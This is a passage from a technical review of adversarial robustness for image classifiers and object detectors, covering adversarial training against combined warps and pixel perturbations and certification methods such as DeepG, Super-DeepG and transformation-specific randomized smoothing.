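Hsiung and colleagues extended combined training to more kinds of change with generalized adversarial training (GAT), which uses images altered by a sequence of changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. GAT uses the composite attack described earlier, which optimises one change at a time and searches for a harmful order. They report that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the resulting models resisted each of these attacks and any combination of them, and outperformed norm-trained models by a significant margin.

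That claim is weaker than it sounds. The composite attacks used PGD, and AutoAttack would have been stronger by about four points on a norm-trained model. GAT also trains on the same kind of search that the composite attack uses for testing, whereas a norm-trained model was never trained on colour changes or rotations from that search. The rotations went only to 10 degrees, with no shifts, so the result does not carry over to the budgets that Rowe and colleagues used.

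A related method from 2025 combines two changes without a warp. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained object detectors, which find and label every object in a picture, to resist patches and patterned clothing that hide a person from the detector. Their training images contain

x + patch + d

where the patch may change a small area by any amount, and d changes every pixel by at most 4/255. For each object, the method places a patch at a random position in the object's bounding box, divides it into smaller squares, and keeps the half of the squares where the loss is most sensitive to the pixel values.

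Training on small patches alone gave little protection against patterned clothing, which covers a much larger area. Doubling the patch size made robustness worse, perhaps because a large patch covers too much of the object for the network to learn from it. Adding the weak perturbation over the whole picture worked better. One detector reached an average precision (a standard detection score) of 60.2% against one clothing attack, 29.7 points above the best earlier defence, and 56.4% against another. As in Rowe's result for warps, making every training image as hard as possible was not the best way to train.

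PBCAT takes about as much computation as standard training. It computes the gradients for the patch, the perturbation and the network's parameters in a single backward pass, and carries the patch and the perturbation over from one step to the next. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh noted that it was unclear how to reuse gradients this way for rotations and shifts, which are not found with PGD. Picking the worst of ten random warps involves no gradient step to reuse, so training against combined attacks still needs those ten extra forward passes.

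## Formal guarantees and what they cover

Attacks give only upper limits on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no image within a stated set changes the model's answer. For an image x with correct label y and a set S(x) of altered versions, it establishes that

f(x') = y for every x' in S(x)

where f(x') is the label that the model gives to x'. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the model is right and the proof succeeds. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, so the true figure lies between it and the accuracy measured under attack. A failed proof does not mean that a harmful image exists, since the bounds in these proofs are often looser than they need to be.

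The guarantee covers only images in the set S(x). The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines certified robustness for a norm ball, the usual choice of S(x). To cover a combined attack, S(x) would have to contain every image T_A(x) + d for which the warp A and the pixel perturbation d are within their budgets.

### Why norm-ball certificates miss warps

One way to certify a norm ball uses the model's lead m(x), the score of the winning class minus the score of the runner-up. Suppose changing an image by an L_2 distance r changes the difference between any two scores by at most K·r, where K is a Lipschitz constant. The label cannot change while K·r is less than m(x), so the certified radius is m(x)/K. With a lead of 0.8 and K = 2, the certified radius is 0.4.

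*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that this certificate takes only one forward pass if the network's Lipschitz constant K is known. Networks built from standard layers other than attention all have a Lipschitz constant, but it is hard to build one with a known constant and certified radii large enough to be useful.

Those radii are small compared with the effect of a warp. In a 32 × 32 colour image with a full-height vertical edge of contrast 0.5, shifting the edge sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 96 values, by 0.5 each. The L_2 distance is 0.5 × √96, or about 4.9.

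*LipNeXt* (2026) compares certified networks for CIFAR-10 at L_2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.42). At the largest radius, two earlier networks in the comparison, both trained with extra synthetic images, have 53.3% certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 42.5% for its own network. The one-pixel shift changes the image by an L_2 distance almost 12 times that radius. The edge could move by at most 0.09 pixel within the radius, and a shift that large would leave nothing for a pixel perturbation.

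Certificates for L_infinity perturbations of 8/255 do not cover this shift either, and certified accuracy is well below the accuracy measured under attack. The best certified accuracy at 8/255 in the 2025 comparison is 35.3%, while the best CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* had 64% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Bounding every pixel over a range of warps

A certificate for warps has to cover a continuous range of angles or shifts, so testing a grid is not enough. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, solve this by bounding what each pixel can become. Their system, DeepG, works as follows:

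1. Divide the range of warps into small pieces, such as 20 pieces of one degree for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way.
2. For each pixel, compute its value at a sample of warps within a piece. Fit one straight line below these values and another above them.
3. Bound how far the true value could cross each line between the samples, and move the line by that amount.
4. Pass the lines through the network with a verifier, a program that bounds the result of each layer in turn. Check that the correct class always has the highest score.
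5. Repeat this for every piece. The certificate holds only if all of them pass.

Balunović and colleagues illustrate steps 2 and 3 with one pixel of an MNIST digit and rotations from 0 to 45 degrees. At angles φ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radian, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line 1.07 − 0.90φ lies at or below all five values, but it might exceed the pixel's value at other angles. Their search shows that it does so by at most 0.10, including the search's tolerance. Lowering the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, therefore gives a valid lower bound for every angle in the range.

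Sloping lines bound each pixel's value much more tightly than a fixed minimum and maximum. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 7.1% for fixed bounds. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified the same share of correctly classified images. The network's accuracy was 71.2%, so this was 62.5% of all test images.

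Certifying several kinds of warp together was harder than certifying one. With rotations of up to 2 degrees and shears of up to 2% on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 54.2% of the correctly classified images. Some tests also changed brightness and contrast, but they applied the same change to every pixel. None let each pixel change independently, so the guarantees don't cover a warp combined with a small pixel perturbation.

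Training on pixel perturbations made warps easier to certify. For MNIST shifts of up to 2 pixels, DeepG certified 12.0% of correctly classified images for a standard network, 20.2% after PGD training on pixel perturbations, 46.5% after training on random shifts and 77.0% after training on both. Balunović and colleagues explain that loose bounds on a warped image resemble noise in its pixel values, and PGD training makes a network more robust to such noise.

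### Adding a pixel perturbation to the bounds

An L_infinity perturbation fits easily into this method. Let κ stand for the warp's parameters, and let l_i(κ) and u_i(κ) be the lower and upper lines for pixel i of the warped image. If the attacker can then change each value by up to ε, the final value x'_i satisfies

l_i(κ) − ε ≤ x'_i ≤ u_i(κ) + ε

The verifier can start from these wider bounds and proceed as before. If it succeeds for every piece of the warp range, the certificate covers the combined attack at full budget. This follows from the definition of the attack, but Balunović and colleagues did not test it.

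One DeepG experiment suggests that wider bounds could reduce the share of images certified. For rotations of up to 2 degrees with scaling of up to 5%, DeepG certified 96.5% of images when the average gap between the lower and upper lines was 0.010. With a less precise search, the average gap was 0.032 and DeepG certified only 54.8%. A pixel budget of 8/255 would widen every gap by 0.063. The comparison is rough because the less precise search may have left very wide gaps at a few important pixels. Training against pixel perturbations could also recover some of the loss.

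### Faster verifiers since 2019

DeepG is slow. On two larger CIFAR-10 networks, Balunović and colleagues needed 528 and 1,652 seconds per image for rotations of only 2 degrees either way. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) returned to fixed bounds, which a graphics processor can compute fast, and trained networks to suit them. Its verifier, FGV, compensates for their looseness with far smaller pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead replaced DeepG's straight lines with more precise bounds made of several line segments.

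*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight lines but computes them with formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. The table gives results for this version, Super-DeepG, and for earlier verifiers. Certified accuracy is a percentage of all test images, and every test covers only rotation.

| Dataset and rotation | Verifier | Network trained for FGV | Certified | Seconds per image |
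|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | DeepG | No | 98.0 | 210.72 |
| MNIST, ±30° | Super-DeepG | No | 98.0 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | DeepG | No | 65.0 | 2,389.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | Super-DeepG | No | 65.0 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | FGV | No | 23.0 | 44.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | FGV | Yes | 63.2 | 1.04 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | Super-DeepG | No | 18.0 | 3.73 |

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The tests on networks not trained for FGV used only 100 images each, so differences of a few points mean little. On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified every image that the network classified correctly. The 18% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, comes from a network with no special training for warps.

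Using smaller pieces improves certification more than using more precise bounds. With six-degree pieces on MNIST, the method with several line segments certified 91% of images and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With one-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98% and still took much less time than the method with several line segments.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the approach to perspective maps and reports far worse results on a real application, a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. The method certified 16% of images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres and 1% when it could turn by one degree. The network had not been trained for robustness. As with attacks, the border affected the results, and certified robustness was higher with borders that repeat the picture's content than with stark ones.

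None of these newer results includes a pixel budget either.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing certifies a model using only its outputs. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the network, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

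For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the certified L_2 radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the votes, p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The true shares would require infinitely many copies, so the defender estimates them from a sample, and the certificate holds only with high probability.

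*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading methods for L_2 certificates. A certified radius of 0.64 is far below the L_2 distance of 4.9 produced by shifting the edge, so ordinary smoothing does not cover warps either.

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended randomized smoothing to image transformations by voting over randomly warped copies of the image. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) note that on ImageNet its guarantee holds only for warps drawn at random from a fixed distribution, not for the worst warp. Their method, Transformation-Specific Smoothing (TSS), removes this restriction, and its guarantee can also cover a pixel perturbation.

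### Certifying a rotation together with a pixel perturbation

TSS covers a rotation with a chain of small L_2 balls, placed along the path that the image follows as it turns:

1. Choose angles at equal intervals across the permitted range, and rotate the image by each.
2. Compute a number M such that every permitted rotation of the image lies within an L_2 distance M of one of these samples.
3. Run the noisy vote on every sampled image. Each has to give the correct label, and R is the smallest of their certified radii.
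4. Certify the image if R > M + r, where r is the L_2 budget of the pixel perturbation.

The last step follows from the triangle inequality. The attacker's image T_A(x) + d is at most r from the rotated image T_A(x), which is at most M from a sample. The attacker's image is therefore at most r + M from that sample and lies inside its certified ball.

In the edge example, with R = 0.64 and r = 0.05, M has to be below 0.59. The image changes by that much when the edge moves 0.12 pixel, so samples 0.24 pixel apart would be close enough. Each ball covers only a tiny part of a large movement, so covering all of it takes many balls.

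M must cover the angles between samples, so TSS divides each interval again, measures the distances at these extra angles, and adds an allowance for the angles between them. This calculation does not use the network, and it took less than two seconds for one set of CIFAR-10 rotations, where Li and colleagues used 556 samples with 200 finer steps in each interval. The votes require much more computation. With up to 10,000 noisy copies per sample, one image could take 5.56 million runs of the network, although TSS stops early when the result is clear.

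Li and colleagues also allowed a uniform change in brightness of up to b_0. If the defender adds a random brightness change with standard deviation σ_b to the noisy copies, the condition becomes

R > √((M + r)² + (σ·b_0/σ_b)²)

The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 500 test images from each dataset, with r = 0.05. The last column gives accuracy under the stronger of two adaptive attacks that used all three changes.

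| Dataset | Rotation and brightness limits | Rotation only | Rotation and brightness | All three | All three, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50°, ±20% | 97.4 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10°, ±10% | 70.6 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30°, ±20% | 63.6 | 61.4 | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | ±30°, ±20% | 30.4 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 36.4 |

These certificates cover the affine warp and the pixel perturbation together. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 30 degrees, the true robust accuracy on these images is between 55.2% and 64.0%, barring the small chance that a certificate is wrong. With scaling of up to 30% instead of rotation, combined with brightness changes of up to 30%, certified accuracy was 51.2% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on ImageNet.

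Certification usually took less than 100 seconds per image on MNIST, less than 200 on CIFAR-10, and about 200 to 2,000 on ImageNet. The noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The ImageNet model for rotations classified 46.2% of them correctly, compared with 74.4% for an undefended model.

Later smoothing methods cover a wider range of transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) covers more complex image transformations, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) covers sequences of transformations for which applying them twice in a row is equivalent to applying them once with different parameters. No certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover an affine warp followed by a norm-bounded pixel perturbation, so TSS remains the most direct result.

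### How small the certified pixel budget is

The 55.2% from TSS is not comparable with the 35.33% that Rowe and colleagues measured after training against combined attacks, because the pixel budgets are too different. The L_2 budget of 0.05 in TSS is enough to change a single colour value by about 13 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by less than a quarter of a step each. Rowe and colleagues used an L_infinity budget of about 8/255, which allows a change of about eight steps in every value. That adds up to an L_2 distance of about 1.74, which is 35 times as large as the TSS budget.

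Smoothing could not raise r to 1.74 at these settings. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies receive the right label, a test with a 0.1% chance of error can show only that p_A is at least 0.9993. With σ = 0.5, the value used for ImageNet rotations, R is about 1.6 before any allowance for the warp. The problem is worse for larger images, since a budget of 4/255 on a 224×224 ImageNet photograph corresponds to an L_2 distance of 6.1.

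More noise would allow larger radii but make images harder to recognise. When Li and colleagues raised the noise level σ from 0.5 to 1 on ImageNet, certified accuracy under rotation fell from 30.4% to 20.0%. Widening the bounds in a system like DeepG looks more promising for L_infinity budgets, because it doesn't require an L_2 ball large enough to contain every permitted perturbation.

### Parameters, interpolation and chance

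The certified warps have few parameters. TSS certifies pixel perturbations combined with rotation or scaling, but not both. It handles shifts separately, in whole pixels and with mirrored borders. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) tests large ImageNet networks under rotation, shift and scaling together, but without a pixel perturbation.

Guarantees for full affine warps would require far more computation. Dividing each of the six parameters into ten pieces gives a million combinations. Super-DeepG took about 0.1 second for each one-degree piece on CIFAR-10, so at that speed one image would take more than a day. The number of samples needed for smoothing grows in the same way, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

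A certificate also assumes a particular way of warping the image. DeepG, Super-DeepG and the rotations in TSS all use bilinear interpolation, so bicubic interpolation could produce an image outside the certified set. TSS also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which avoids problems at the corners but discards about 21% of a square image.

A pixel budget can cover small departures from the assumed warp, but an L_2 budget of 0.05 may not cover the rounding of pixel values in an image file. If rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 of a step, their L_2 norm is about 0.06 for a full CIFAR-10 image and 0.44 for an ImageNet photograph. Many certified images can probably tolerate somewhat larger perturbations than the budget allows, but the stated guarantee does not cover them.

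Each TSS certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of sampling error. Bound propagation has no such error, which is why Cohen and colleagues chose it over smoothing for their work on aircraft landing systems.
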